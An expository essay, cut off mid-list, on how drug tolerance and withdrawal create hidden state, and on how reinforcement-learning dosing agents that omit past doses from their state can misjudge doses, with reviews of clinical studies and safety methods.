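A model of a real body probably needs more than one $M$. *A conceptual model for understanding post-release opioid-related overdose risk* describes people who raise their dose as they become tolerant to the euphoria, then quickly lose their tolerance to the drug's effect on breathing when they stop. Withdrawal can also cause symptoms, such as seizures, that are not simply the reverse of the drug's effects.

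### Why a taper softens the drop

A taper is a gradual reduction in dose. Immediately after a cut, the effect is twice the new level minus the adaptation to the old one. The effect then recovers as $M$ falls to match the new level. Five equal cuts from a level of 10 give the following results if the person adapts fully between cuts.

| Cut in level | Effect right after the cut | Effect after adapting |
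|---|---|---|
| 10 to 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 to 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 to 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 to 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 to 0 | −2 | 0 |

The lowest point is −2, compared with −10 after a sudden stop, because most of the adaptation has faded by the time the drug is gone. The last cut always causes a drop below zero equal to the last dose, which is a reason to finish on a very small dose.

Most of a taper's benefit comes from the time between cuts. If $M$ halves every week, the lowest point is −2.3 when the five cuts come three weeks apart, but −8.3 when they come one day apart, which is hardly better than stopping at once. An agent that plans a taper therefore needs an estimate of $M$, or enough of the dose history to calculate one. A taper doesn't protect someone who later goes back to the old dose, since $M$ ends up at zero whether they taper or stop at once.

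### Models fitted to real drugs

Pharmacologists have published many models of this kind. Gårdmark, Brynne and colleagues (1999), in *Interchangeability and Predictive Performance of Empirical Tolerance Models*, compared seven of them. One, by Porchet, Benowitz and Sheiner, describes how nicotine raises the heart rate:

$$E = E_0 + \frac{S\,C_p}{1 + C_t/TC_{50}}, \qquad \frac{dC_t}{dt} = k_{t0}\,(C_p - C_t)$$

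Here $C_p$ is the plasma level and $C_t$, the level in a hypothetical tolerance compartment, corresponds to $M$. The heart rate without nicotine, $E_0$, is 61.2 beats per minute, and $S$ is 1.31 beats per minute for each µg/L. The effect halves when $C_t$ reaches a $TC_{50}$ of 7.72 µg/L. The estimate of $k_{t0}$ is 0.02 per minute, so tolerance has a half-life of ln 2/0.02, or about 35 minutes. At a steady 20 µg/L, the predicted rise in heart rate is 26 beats per minute at first and only 7 once tolerance is complete.

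This model includes tolerance but not withdrawal. Its adaptation term divides the drug's effect, so when the nicotine is gone there is no effect left to divide, and the heart rate goes straight back to 61.2. An earlier model that Gårdmark's group fitted to morphine's effect on pain subtracts the adaptation term instead, as $2C - M$ does, so it predicts a rebound when the drug is stopped. Another published model of morphine and pain predicts no rebound, so whether stopping a drug is predicted to do harm can depend on which model is used.

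A tolerance model can fit existing data well and still predict the effects of a new dosing schedule poorly. Gårdmark and colleagues simulated a data set from each of the seven models and then fitted the other models to it. At least two models described every data set well, but for four of the seven data sets, the models that fitted well made different predictions for new dosing schedules. How well a model predicted depended mostly on the design of the original study, not on the type of model. A designer who fits a tolerance variable to records in which nobody stopped the drug would have little basis for predicting what happens when someone stops.

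Time since the last dose and total exposure are simpler substitutes for $M$, but these also have problems. *Neuroadaptation in Nicotine Addiction* reports that smokers' withdrawal can begin anywhere from a few minutes to more than four weeks after a cigarette, while the speed at which people break down nicotine varies only two- to fourfold. *Exposure-driven tolerance modeling of efpeglenatide-induced nausea or vomiting using repeated time-to-event analysis* uses total exposure to model tolerance to the nausea caused by a diabetes drug. In its model, full tolerance cuts the maximum effect by 83%. This is useful for planning how fast to raise the dose, but total exposure never falls, so a patient who comes back after a year's break would still count as tolerant.

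### Overdose after a break

People in prison often have to use less of a drug or stop, and many go back to using it after release. *Release from Prison* (Binswanger, Stern and colleagues, 2007) linked the records of 30,237 people released from Washington State prisons to national death records. In the first two weeks after release, their risk of dying from an overdose was 129 times that of other state residents of the same age, sex and race (95% confidence interval 89 to 186). Overdoses caused 27 of the 38 deaths in those two weeks.

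Much of that ratio arises because heavy drug use is far more common among people who go to prison than among other residents. In *Meta-analysis of drug-related deaths soon after release from prison*, Merrall, Kariminia and colleagues (2010) made a better comparison, between the first two weeks after release and the next ten weeks for the same groups of people. The six studies they analysed included 612 drug-related deaths.

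| Place | Drug-related death rate, weeks 1–2 relative to weeks 3–12 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 7.5 | 5.7 to 9.9 |
| Australia | 4.0 | 3.4 to 4.8 |
| Washington State | 8.4 | 5.0 to 14.2 |
| New Mexico | 3.1 | 1.3 to 7.1 |

Lasting differences between prisoners and everyone else cannot explain these ratios. The deaths may come even earlier than two-week averages suggest. *Characteristics of deaths due to drug‐related causes among individuals recently released* (Roberts, Strang and Copeland, 2026) collected 597 such deaths from UK coroners' records. Of the 309 with a known interval since release, 140 came on the day of release or the day after, an average of 70 a day, compared with about 4 a day between one week and one month. Coroners may be more likely to note the exact interval when it is very short, so the true contrast could be smaller.

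Lost tolerance is one reason the harm of a dose depends on a person's history of drug use. In the interviews for *Changes in the development of opioid tolerance on re-exposure*, about half of those who had gone back to heroin after a break said they took less than before, but others took the same amount. Some of them assumed their bodies could still handle it.

Loss of tolerance is not the only explanation for overdose deaths after release from prison. Merrall and colleagues also mention celebration on release, purer drugs outside prison, and mixing heroin with alcohol or sedatives. *Drug use among people in prison* adds poor living conditions and limited access to services. In Washington State, 50 of the 103 overdose deaths over the whole study involved cocaine and 18 involved heroin, and losing opioid tolerance does not make cocaine more toxic. The UK deaths fit the tolerance explanation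 better, with opioids implicated in 91%, but 60% involved more than one drug.

If lost tolerance is the main cause, giving prisoners methadone or a similar opioid should help, because it maintains their tolerance. *Receipt of Opioid Agonist Treatment in provincial correctional facilities in British Columbia* found that treated people had fewer nonfatal overdoses in the month after release. The treatment may also have kept them in touch with doctors, so this finding does not isolate the effect of tolerance. Merrall and colleagues looked for the same benefit in New South Wales, where prisons had offered methadone since the late 1980s, but found that the excess risk in the first two weeks had grown from 2.7 times in 1988–92 to 5.1 times in 1998–2002. That result is hard to interpret because heroin in Australia became roughly three times purer in the late 1990s.

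### Detoxification and substitution treatment

Strang, McCambridge and colleagues (2003), in *Loss of tolerance and overdose mortality after inpatient opiate detoxification*, tested the tolerance explanation more directly. They followed 137 patients in a 28-day programme and grouped them by how much tolerance they had probably lost. Three patients died of overdoses within four months. All three were among the 37 who had completed the programme and lost their tolerance, and none were among the 43 who had not completed detoxification and were still tolerant. If the deaths had been randomly distributed across the 137 patients, the chance of all three occurring in that group of 37 would be about 2%. This is suggestive, but one death in another group would have weakened the result, and the researchers asked for replication.

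Later studies found the opposite, with overdose more common among people whose treatment ended early. The Norwegian study *Mortality among drug users after discharge from inpatient treatment* followed 276 people. Six died of opiate overdoses in the first four weeks after discharge, and all six had dropped out of treatment. In *Admissions to publicly-funded residential treatment for opioid use disorder*, Rebić, Hamzat and colleagues (2026) found that 1.4% of clients in Ontario had a fatal or nonfatal opioid overdose within 28 days of discharge, compared with 2.0% of those who chose to leave early and 2.8% of those the programme discharged early.

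These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an overdose after treatment requires both lost tolerance and a return to the drug. People who drop out after two or three weeks without opioids may have lost much of their tolerance, and they are probably more likely to start using again. Whether someone completed a programme is therefore a poor proxy for $M$, and an agent would do better with a record of the doses and their dates.

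Substitution treatment, in which doctors prescribe methadone or buprenorphine in place of heroin, has dangerous periods just after it starts and just after it stops. ACP Internist's *Risk for death higher at start of and immediately after opiate substitution* (2010) reports on a UK study by Cornish and colleagues. The death rate in the first two weeks of treatment was 3.1 times the rate during the rest of treatment (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.6). In the first two weeks after treatment stopped, it was 9 times that same baseline (5.4 to 14.9), and after the fourth week it fell to 1.9 times. Some patients may have left treatment because they had already relapsed, so stopping probably did not cause all of the increase.

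Starting treatment is dangerous partly because the doctor does not know the patient's tolerance. According to *The Role of Risk or Contributory Death Factors in Methadone-Related Fatalities*, as little as 20 mg of methadone can fatally depress breathing in someone without tolerance, and investigators have trouble determining a person's tolerance even at a post-mortem.

### Cutting long-term opioid prescriptions

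The evidence on patients with prescriptions is more mixed. Agnoli, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis*, studied people on stable, long-term, higher-dose opioids. There were 9.3 overdoses per 100 person-years after a taper began and 5.5 in periods without a taper, a ratio of 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 1.85). For mental health crises, the rates were 7.6 and 3.3, a ratio of 2.28 (1.96 to 2.65).

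Faster tapers and tapers from higher starting doses had worse outcomes, which fits the adaptation model. The overdose rate was 9% higher for each 10% increase in the fastest monthly reduction. But doctors may taper quickly because a patient is already in trouble, which would produce the same pattern.

*Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022) compared 19,377 patients with themselves before the taper, which removes fixed differences between people. One to two years after the taper began, the rate of overdose or withdrawal was 1.57 times its pre-taper level. Withdrawal seems unlikely to last that long. Untreated pain, a switch to illegal drugs, and an illness that was already getting worse could all contribute.

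Other studies do not fit the simple model. Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, examined 415,123 episodes of stable treatment. They found slightly more overdoses and suicides with tapering than with a steady dose, but no significant difference between a steady dose and an abrupt stop, which should be the worst option under the model. In *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, a study from British Columbia, tapering either had no clear link with overdose or was linked to a lower risk, depending on the group. About 70% of those patients took lower doses than anyone in Agnoli's study.

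*Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* studied patients who had recently moved to long-term, higher-dose treatment. Those who began with a reduction of 20% to 40% had 0.40 times the hazard of overdose (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.78). This may be because they had had less time to adapt than people who had taken opioids for years. If so, the same cut from the same dose could protect one patient and harm another, and an agent would need to know how long each had been treated to tell them apart.

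Nearly all of this evidence comes from administrative records, which can show that a pharmacy stopped supplying a drug but not that the patient stopped taking it. Dhillon, Gou and colleagues, in *Does Opioid Tapering Reduce Long-Term Opioid-Related Harms*, found 15 eligible studies with 826,726 participants. All were observational, and 14 used administrative data.

The US public health agency CDC (2022) advises doctors not to stop opioids abruptly unless the patient's life is in danger. For people who have taken them for a year or more, it suggests cutting the dose by about 10% a month or more slowly. In one study it reviewed, staying off opioids for at least three months was associated with about half the overdose risk, while variation in the dose raised the risk. Both results are compatible with the danger coming from a mismatch between the dose and the body's adaptation to the drug.

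### Stopping benzodiazepines

Sudden withdrawal from benzodiazepines, sedatives such as diazepam (Valium), can cause seizures. In *Benzodiazepine Discontinuation and Mortality Among Patients Receiving Long-Term Benzodiazepine Therapy*, Maust, Petzold and colleagues (2023) used insurance claims for 353,576 long-term users to imitate a trial in which patients either stopped within six months or continued. They expected stopping to reduce deaths.

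| | Died within a year, stopped | Died within a year, continued | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recent opioid prescription | 5.5% | 3.5% | 2.1 (1.9 to 2.3) |
| Recent opioid prescription | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.4 (2.2 to 2.7) |

The intervals are narrow because the study is large, but they do not account for unmeasured differences between the groups. Doctors may stop these drugs in patients who have started falling, become confused or developed liver disease, and such patients are more likely to die whether or not they stop the drug. The claims did not show why patients stopped or what they died of. They also did not show how quickly patients stopped, so the study cannot separate the harm of a sudden stop from the harm of a careful taper.

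The *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* (2025) raises the same objections and does not treat this result as outweighing the evidence that long-term use is harmful. It cites two randomised trials of programmes to help people stop, one with no major adverse events among 303 patients and the other with a single adverse event among 359. If all 303 had stopped and the estimate of 2.1 percentage points applied to them, about six extra deaths would be expected in a year. But the first trial followed people for only six months and interviewed only those who completed it. Volunteers for such trials may also find stopping easier than most long-term users do. The trials are reassuring about supported, voluntary tapers but provide little evidence about what happens when a prescription suddenly ends.

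The guideline advises against stopping abruptly for patients who are likely to be physically dependent. It suggests starting with dose cuts of 5% to 10% every two to four weeks and adjusting the pace to the patient's response. In the model, that response gives some information about $M$, which nobody can measure directly.

### When tolerance depends on the place

Experiments by the psychologist Shepard Siegel suggest that part of the missing variable can lie outside the body, in the environment where the drug is taken. *Pavlovian conditioning as a risk factor of heroin 'overdose' death* (Gerevich, Bácskai and colleagues, 2005) summarises the work. Siegel's group gave rats repeated opiate doses in one environment and then a much larger dose, either in the same environment or in a different one. The large dose had a substantially smaller effect in the familiar environment. Rats that received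 it in the unfamiliar one quickly showed signs of overdose, and some died.

The proposed mechanism is the conditioning Pavlov found in dogs that salivated at a signal for food. After an animal has received the drug in the same surroundings enough times, those surroundings trigger the body's counter-response in advance. Elsewhere, the counter-response is weaker, so the drug has a stronger effect. In the notation above, suppose that the adaptation works fully at home and not at all elsewhere. A person with $C = 10$ and $M = 10$ would then feel an effect of 10 at home and 20 in a strange place, with the same dose, blood level and dose history.

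Studies in people provide some evidence of this. O'Brien gave detoxified heroin users 4 mg of the opioid hydromorphone on two occasions. Their bodies reacted more strongly when an infusion delivered it without warning than when they injected it themselves. Seven of ten overdose survivors Siegel interviewed had taken the drug somewhere they did not associate with it. In a Barcelona emergency room, 52% of 54 overdose patients had injected in an unusual setting, compared with none of 22 heroin users who came in for other reasons.

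The experiments are more convincing than the interviews, because people who inject in unfamiliar places may also be rushed, alone or using a new supply. Gerevich and colleagues describe a 26-year-old man who died after injecting his usual half gram of heroin in a public toilet, having taken the same amount at home the day before. Friends who had bought from the same dealer reported no problems, but that is weak evidence about the strength of his dose.

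If Siegel's account is right, an agent would need to know the setting of each past dose as well as its size and time. Observing where the patient is now would not be enough, because a place offers protection only if the patient has taken the drug there before. A patient moved from home to a hospital bed could therefore react more strongly to a dose that had been safe the day before.

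## What does a learning agent do when past doses are missing from its state?

An agent still learns to prefer some doses to others when its training leaves out a patient's tolerance, their total dose or the place where they usually take the drug. Researchers call two situations aliased when they differ in ways that matter but give the agent the same state. The agent's behavior in an aliased state depends on how it learns and which patients it learned from.

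### How training averages patients who look alike

Many dosing agents use Q-learning or a method built on the same idea. Q-learning keeps an estimate, $Q(z,a)$, of the return from taking action $a$ in agent state $z$ and choosing the best-looking actions after that. Following each step, it nudges the estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(z,a) \leftarrow Q(z,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(z',a') - Q(z,a)\,\big]$$

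Here $z'$ is the next agent state and α is a small step size. Many small updates amount to taking an average. A deep Q-network, or DQN, does the same with a neural network in place of a table of values.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out what this average contains when one agent state covers several environment states $s$. Under certain conditions, Q-learning settles on

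$$Q(z,a) = \sum_s P(s \mid z,a)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big].$$

The weight $P(s \mid z,a)$ is the share of training cases with agent state $z$ and action $a$ in which the environment was in state $s$. With aliasing, the mix of training cases affects the final values, whereas in an MDP it does not, as long as the agent tries every action in every state often enough. Given the payoffs of the two opioid patients, for instance, the preferred dose switches from low to high once about 87% of the training patients are tolerant. An agent trained at the pain clinic, where 90% are tolerant, would therefore keep giving everyone the high dose in an emergency department where half the patients had never taken an opioid.

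Training an agent on records of doctors' decisions can make the problem worse. Singh and colleagues' agent gathers its own data and chooses actions from its observations alone, so the mix of patients is the same for every action. Doctors often know things that the training records omit. Suppose they had read the pharmacy file, so that 98% of high doses went to tolerant patients and 98% of low doses to unexposed ones. The average payoff in the data is then 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = +7.8 for high doses and 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 5 = +3.8 for low ones. An agent without the file learns that high doses work better, and more records from the same doctors would only strengthen that conclusion. It gives everyone a high dose and, with equal numbers of each patient, averages −45, whereas the doctors averaged nearly +6.

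A randomised trial would remove that bias, but Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) point out in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* that even the best rule learned from a perfect trial can do worse than doctors who know something the trial did not record. They propose treating the doctor's choice as information. In the opioid example, a doctor who intends to give a high dose has in effect revealed that the patient is tolerant. Their rules follow the doctor until switching to the algorithm should do better, and the algorithm can use the doctor's choices up to then. This requires a record of what doctors would have done, and Laurendeau and colleagues note that doctors have little reason to report their intentions once an algorithm makes the decisions.

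Aliasing can also hide a delayed harm from an agent that knew which drug it was giving. Suppose drug A does unseen damage that brings a reward of −100 two steps later, drug B does none, and patients on either drug look the same in between. If half the training patients receive each drug, Q-learning values the in-between state at −50 and, with no discounting, passes −50 back to both drugs. The agent then chooses between them on their immediate benefits alone. Singh and colleagues give an example with the same structure for TD(0), a simpler method that evaluates a fixed policy. A method that averages the total reward over complete runs would get the right answers, −100 and 0, because it never relies on the value of the ambiguous state. This may partly explain why, as *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes, Q-learning often does poorly when agents see only part of the environment, while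 methods aimed more directly at total reward often do very well.

### The price of having no memory

Singh and colleagues also asked how much an agent can lose by acting on its latest observation alone. Their example has two environment states that look the same and two actions. It is abstract, but it exactly matches a drug that a patient should take every other day:

| | Dose today | No dose today |
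|---|---|---|
| Dose yesterday | −R | +R |
| No dose yesterday | +R | −R |

An agent that remembers yesterday's action can alternate and earn R every day. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, its return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent without memory that always makes the same choice, either to dose or not to dose, at best earns R on the first day and loses R on every later day, for a return of 1 − 9 = −8. The gap is 18 and grows in proportion to R, so the loss from missing memory has no upper limit. Singh and colleagues conclude from this example that the general hope that performance degrades gracefully as a problem departs from the Markov assumption is "unfounded".

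An agent that decides by coin toss each day is right half the time and has an expected return of 0, which beats both fixed policies. Randomizing helps because the agent's choices determine the next hidden state. Dosing every day keeps the patient in the one state where dosing is wrong, and a coin toss sometimes gets them out of it. Randomizing had no such benefit with the two opioid patients, because the agent's choice did not affect which patient it faced.

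Singh and colleagues recommended searching among random policies because the alternative, estimating the hidden state, required a lot of computation and strong assumptions about the environment. For dosing, the example seems to me to support giving the agent memory more than using a random policy, because the random policy still harms the patient on half of all days, and remembering a single fact would raise the return from 0 to 10.

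### Four agents and one virtual patient

Basu and colleagues measured the harm of leaving past doses out of the state in a more realistic setting, an FDA-approved simulator of type 1 diabetes. They picked one adult at random from its 30 virtual patients. To simplify the task, they removed sensor noise, cut the largest dose from 30 units to 5, and started each run with blood glucose between 150 and 195. Besides the terms already described, their "zone reward" has a small penalty of −1 for readings outside the target that are moving the wrong way.

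They compared a handwritten rule with three trained agents. ADRQN uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Effective-DQN is an ordinary DQN with one extra input, the residual dose. This is the total $e_t$ defined earlier, of which a fraction λ survives each step.

| Agent | Information used | Behaviour in ten test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dose | Current glucose | Gave up to 5 units when glucose was high and none below 150; every run ended with glucose too low |
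| DQN | Current glucose | Gave 1 unit at every step |
| ADRQN | Current glucose and a 15-step dose history | Used the full range of doses, mostly sparingly, but often gave too much after meals |
| Effective-DQN | Current glucose and residual dose | Gave 1 unit or nothing; no run ended with glucose too low |

The fixed rule fails because it stops giving insulin too late. When it stops at a reading of 150, the insulin it gave at 195 is still working.

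DQN earned only slightly more reward than the fixed rule. During training it spent little time with high glucose but often drove glucose too low, which Basu and colleagues describe as learning to overdose. This seems at odds with the tiny doses in the test runs. Random exploration during training may explain some of the difference, but small doses also add up. Under the residual-dose formula, giving 1 unit at every step makes the insulin in the body build towards 1/(1 − λ) units, which is 10 if λ is 0.9, or twice the largest single dose. DQN's constant dose looks like a compromise, averaged over cases the agent couldn't tell apart. Large doses sometimes led to disaster, depending on how much insulin was already in the body, and giving nothing let glucose climb.

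ADRQN and Effective-DQN earned similar rewards, both well above DQN's. Training for 10,000 episodes took about 129 minutes with Effective-DQN and about 360 with ADRQN, though Basu and colleagues say some of the difference may come from their implementations. ADRQN also takes longer to train as its history gets longer, while the residual dose remains a single number.

The agents earned similar rewards but differed in safety. ADRQN's overdoses after meals ended runs with low glucose, which Basu and colleagues consider more dangerous than high glucose, but the reward is −100 for either. Effective-DQN's clean record is encouraging but comes from only ten runs with one virtual patient and one starting level. Its state is also not fully Markov. Basu and colleagues note that the agents could not see meals, the delay before insulin reaches the blood, or glucose released by the liver, among other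 things. A separate toy task better isolates the effect of past actions. An agent pushed a block across a slippery floor, and each push kept the block moving for several steps. Adding the decaying total of past pushes to the state consistently improved on ordinary Q-learning.

Basu and colleagues included a dose penalty in the reward because high insulin doses can lead to insulin resistance, in which small doses stop working. Resistance develops slowly, but the penalty, $0.1a^2$, depends only on the current dose. It is 2.5 for a single dose of 5 units and 0.5 in total for five doses of 1 unit, and a given dose has the same penalty whether it is the patient's first or thousandth. DQN gave 1 unit at every step, which reduced its reward by only 0.1 per step, compared with the reward of 10 for a reading in the target zone. The residual dose does not track resistance either, because it fades along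 with the insulin.

### What published dosing agents kept in their states

Basu and colleagues criticise several earlier dosing papers for not discussing the prolonged effects of drugs, but some of the agents in those papers had a record of recent doses. Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford (2016), in *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*, trained an agent to dose heparin, which prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. Its inputs included the heparin dose over the previous four hours and the probabilities of a few hidden states, which a statistical model estimated from the patient's measurements so far. Lin, Stanley and colleagues, in *A Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Approach to Medication Dosing and Surveillance*, gave a later heparin agent the doses and clotting times from the previous three hours. Basu and colleagues also mention an insulin agent with four hours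 of glucose and insulin data, and a warfarin agent with a dosing history.

A few hours of past doses can capture much of a fast-acting drug's effect, but they leave out what happened before the patient arrived. Missing history also affects how researchers judge the agents. Both heparin teams found better results in patients whose actual doses were close to the agent's recommendations. Lin and colleagues adjusted for factors including age, weight and severity of illness, but suspect that some large disagreements between doctors and the agent arose from clinical factors missing from the records. If so, a doctor who departed from the recommendation may have had a good reason that neither the agent nor the evaluation could take into account.

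*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Critical Care Pain Management with Morphine* (Lopez-Martinez, Eschenfeldt and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent whose state includes the patient's pain score, heart rate, breathing rate and other painkillers, but doesn't mention earlier morphine. The paper gives morphine's half-life as three to four hours, so equal hourly doses would build up to about five or six times the amount in one dose. The study also excluded continuous infusions, keeping only single injections, which made up 59% of morphine administrations. A patient already on an infusion could therefore look to the agent like one receiving no morphine.

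Doctors gave morphine injections in only 5.8% of the recorded hours, and the agent recommended more continuous dosing. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues defend this by citing earlier research in which continuous dosing relieved pain at least as well, with no increase in acute adverse effects. Tolerance and withdrawal are not acute effects, and the agent's reward has no term for either. The reward includes a breathing penalty, but it levels off, so six breaths a minute is penalized almost as much as none. Pain and breathing carry equal weight. With heart rate held fixed, the formula gives a patient who has no pain and is not breathing a slightly higher score than one with the worst possible pain and normal breathing. In reality, the heart rate would soon change too. The team presents the work as an illustration that would need extensive testing before any clinical use.

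*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It has six physiological variables, and the policy chooses treatment from the patient's current state. The paper acknowledges that such a policy must treat patients with the same readings alike, even if their bodies respond differently. It also notes that standard formulations omit the time between decisions, so a reading one hour after a dose can look like a reading eight hours after it. The simulator accounts for elapsed time, but a variable for elapsed time does not record how much of a drug the patient has received.

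*medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) instead updates a learned summary at each step from the previous summary, the last treatment and the new measurements. This summary could retain information about every dose in the hospital record, but whether it does depends on training, in which the model learns to predict measurements, rewards and the end of the stay. The treatment reward for sepsis covers organ failure, blood lactate and survival. Training therefore does little to make the summary retain a dose total whose harm would appear only after the patient leaves.

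Maier, Hartung and colleagues (2020) make the clearest attempt to track a harm that builds up, in *Reinforcement learning and Bayesian data assimilation for model-informed precision dosing in oncology*. They studied paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug that lowers the number of neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection. Doctors grade this side effect from 0 to 4, and it tends to worsen over repeated cycles, so the agent's state includes the grades from all earlier cycles, along with age, sex and the neutrophil count before treatment. This is practical because treatment lasts only six cycles. Before the last dose there are five earlier grades, which allow 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, far fewer than in a task with hourly decisions. The reward uses only the latest grade. It is −2 for grade 4, +1 for grades 1 to 3 and −1 for grade 0, which suggests that the dose was too weak. Leaving the history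 out of the reward makes sense because the history helps the agent predict the next grade, and that grade can then be scored without knowing how the patient reached it.

*Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (Kiram, Youkana and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a history helps when the agent cannot observe the harm directly. In the simulator, chemotherapy kills normal cells as well as tumour cells, and a run ends if normal cells fall below 70% of their starting number. The agents observed everything in one condition, while in the other the number of normal cells was hidden and the remaining measurements were noisy. The recurrent agents trained on 32-step sequences of observations, doses and rewards.

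| Agent | Memory | Score with full information | Score with hidden cells and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| rTD3 | Yes | 389 | 380 |
| rPPO | Yes | – | 308 |
| TD3 | No | 368 | −50 |
| SAC | No | 348 | −154 |

The scores without memory also varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations above 200. The experiment hid the cells and added noise at the same time, and memory helps with both, so the table does not show how much of memory's benefit came from each. Every agent could still see a noisy measurement of the drug in the blood, so none lacked all trace of past doses. A history of 32 steps can be enough here because normal cells in the simulator grow back, whereas much of the heart damage from doxorubicin does not heal.

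### When an imperfect state is good enough

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, thought that lacking a perfect Markov state is probably not a severe problem for an agent. Singh and colleagues' example shows that this is not always true, but it often is in practice. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that policies without memory can do fairly well in many partially observable tasks, even though finding the best one is computationally hard. Kiram and colleagues' results with full information show that memory adds little when the current measurements already contain what matters.

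The risk of leaving out past doses depends on how often they would change the best action and how much harm a wrong action does. An agent can safely ignore past doses if the drug wears off before the next decision, or if the same dose is best whatever came before. It can also do without them if mistakes show up quickly and are easy to reverse. For example, a robot that drifts off course because it does not know its speed can correct itself at the next reading. With insulin, a glucose reading may show the mistake only when the body already has too much insulin to avoid dangerously low glucose. Heart failure from doxorubicin may appear years after the last dose.

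When harmful histories are rare, it is hard to tell from the average return whether the agent's state omits something important. Suppose one patient in a thousand has lost their tolerance, and giving them the usual dose scores 104 points lower than giving them the right one. The average then falls by only about 0.1 per patient, so the agent's state looks good enough.

### Safety methods that inherit the gap

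A designer might hope to catch such harms with a separate safety method, but many of these methods use the same state as the agent. An impact penalty, for example, discourages an agent from changing the world more than its task requires. One simple version is

$$r'_t = r_t - \beta\, d\big(z_{t+1},\, z^{0}_{t+1}\big),$$

where $z_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, $z^0_{t+1}$ is the state that would have followed if it had done nothing, $d$ measures the difference between them, and β sets the size of the penalty. If a dose of doxorubicin damages the heart without changing anything in the agent state, $d$ is zero and so is the penalty. Adding the cumulative dose to the state would make the change visible, though the designer would still have to choose a $d$ that counts a late dose as worse than an early one.

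Withdrawal is harder for this method to handle. If the baseline is giving no drug, stopping a drug abruptly counts as having no impact, because the two states in the formula are the same. Continuing the drug counts as having an impact, because it prevents the withdrawal that would otherwise follow. The penalty therefore favours stopping abruptly, even when the state includes past doses. The designer needs a different baseline, such as continuing the patient's current dose.

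Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address harm to individuals more directly. They say that an action harms a patient if the outcome is worse than it would have been under a reference action. The harm rate of action $a$ is the share of patients in state $x$ for whom this is true:

$$HR(x; a, a') = \Pr\big(Y_t(a) < Y_t(a') \mid X_t = x\big)$$

Here $Y_t(a)$ is the outcome at step $t$ under action $a$, and $a'$ is the reference action. The method subtracts β times the harm rate from the outcome and trains on the result. In tests on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, an agent trained without the penalty had an estimated harm rate of 0.268 and an average outcome of 6.06. With β = 5, and assuming no correlation between a patient's outcomes under different treatments, the estimated harm rate fell to 0.081 and the average outcome to 5.11.

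This improves on maximising the average, but it does not distinguish between patients with the same state. At the pain clinic where nine patients in ten are tolerant, high doses harm one in ten compared with low doses, so the high dose has a harm rate of 0.1 for every patient. With the payoffs used earlier, the agent gives everyone the high dose if β is below 31 and the low dose if β is above 31, so no value of β gives each patient the right dose. The definition also compares outcomes only at the same step as the action. If a dose causes heart failure years later but its outcome on the day is no worse than the reference action's, the harm rate does not count the heart failure.

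Li and colleagues state that their method assumes the next state and the expected outcome satisfy the Markov property, and that the state includes every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and its results. A designer could try to meet these conditions by adding the relevant dose history to $X_t$. But the harm rates reported for the HIV patients are also estimated from $X_t$, so if it omitted a relevant part of the patients' history, the estimated harm could fall while the actual harm did not.

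## How can missing history be detected in data?

Researchers can use records of past decisions to check whether an agent's state has the Markov property. They first predict the next state or reward from the current state and action, then add earlier states or actions as inputs. If the prediction improves, the state is missing relevant information.

*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) turns this idea into a score. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two simpler models then predict the forest's errors, one from the same inputs and the other from those inputs plus the two previous steps. The score is the fraction by which the extra steps reduce the squared error, so it is zero if they don't help.

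In one experiment, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart without seeing how fast either was moving. The score was 0.42 on data from a trained agent but 0.002 on data from an agent that moved at random, although the same information was missing from both. The agent earned 43 points without the speeds and the maximum of 500 when two earlier observations were added. In a larger experiment, Mysore added sensor noise that carried over from one step to the next. As the carry-over increased, the score rose in 7 of 16 combinations of task and learning method but fell in 8, apparently because the forest had learned the noise pattern itself. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a state is complete.

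### A test for choosing the length of history

In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) developed a formal test with a controlled false-alarm rate. It checks whether errors in predicting what happens next are related to errors in inferring what happened before.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that several patients have a glucose reading of 150 and are currently receiving no insulin. An hour ago, half of them took 4 units and half took none. In the next hour, glucose falls to 110 in the first group and stays at 150 in the second. A model that uses only the current state predicts 130 for everyone, so its errors are −20 for the first group and +20 for the second. A second model estimates the earlier dose from the current state and predicts 2 units for everyone, so its errors are +2 and −2. The product of the two errors is −40 in both groups. If the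 earlier dose had no effect on the next reading beyond what the current state already captures, the products would average zero.

The full procedure has five steps.

1. Divide the patients into groups. Train the models on some groups and calculate the errors on the others, so that a model cannot look accurate by memorising its own data.
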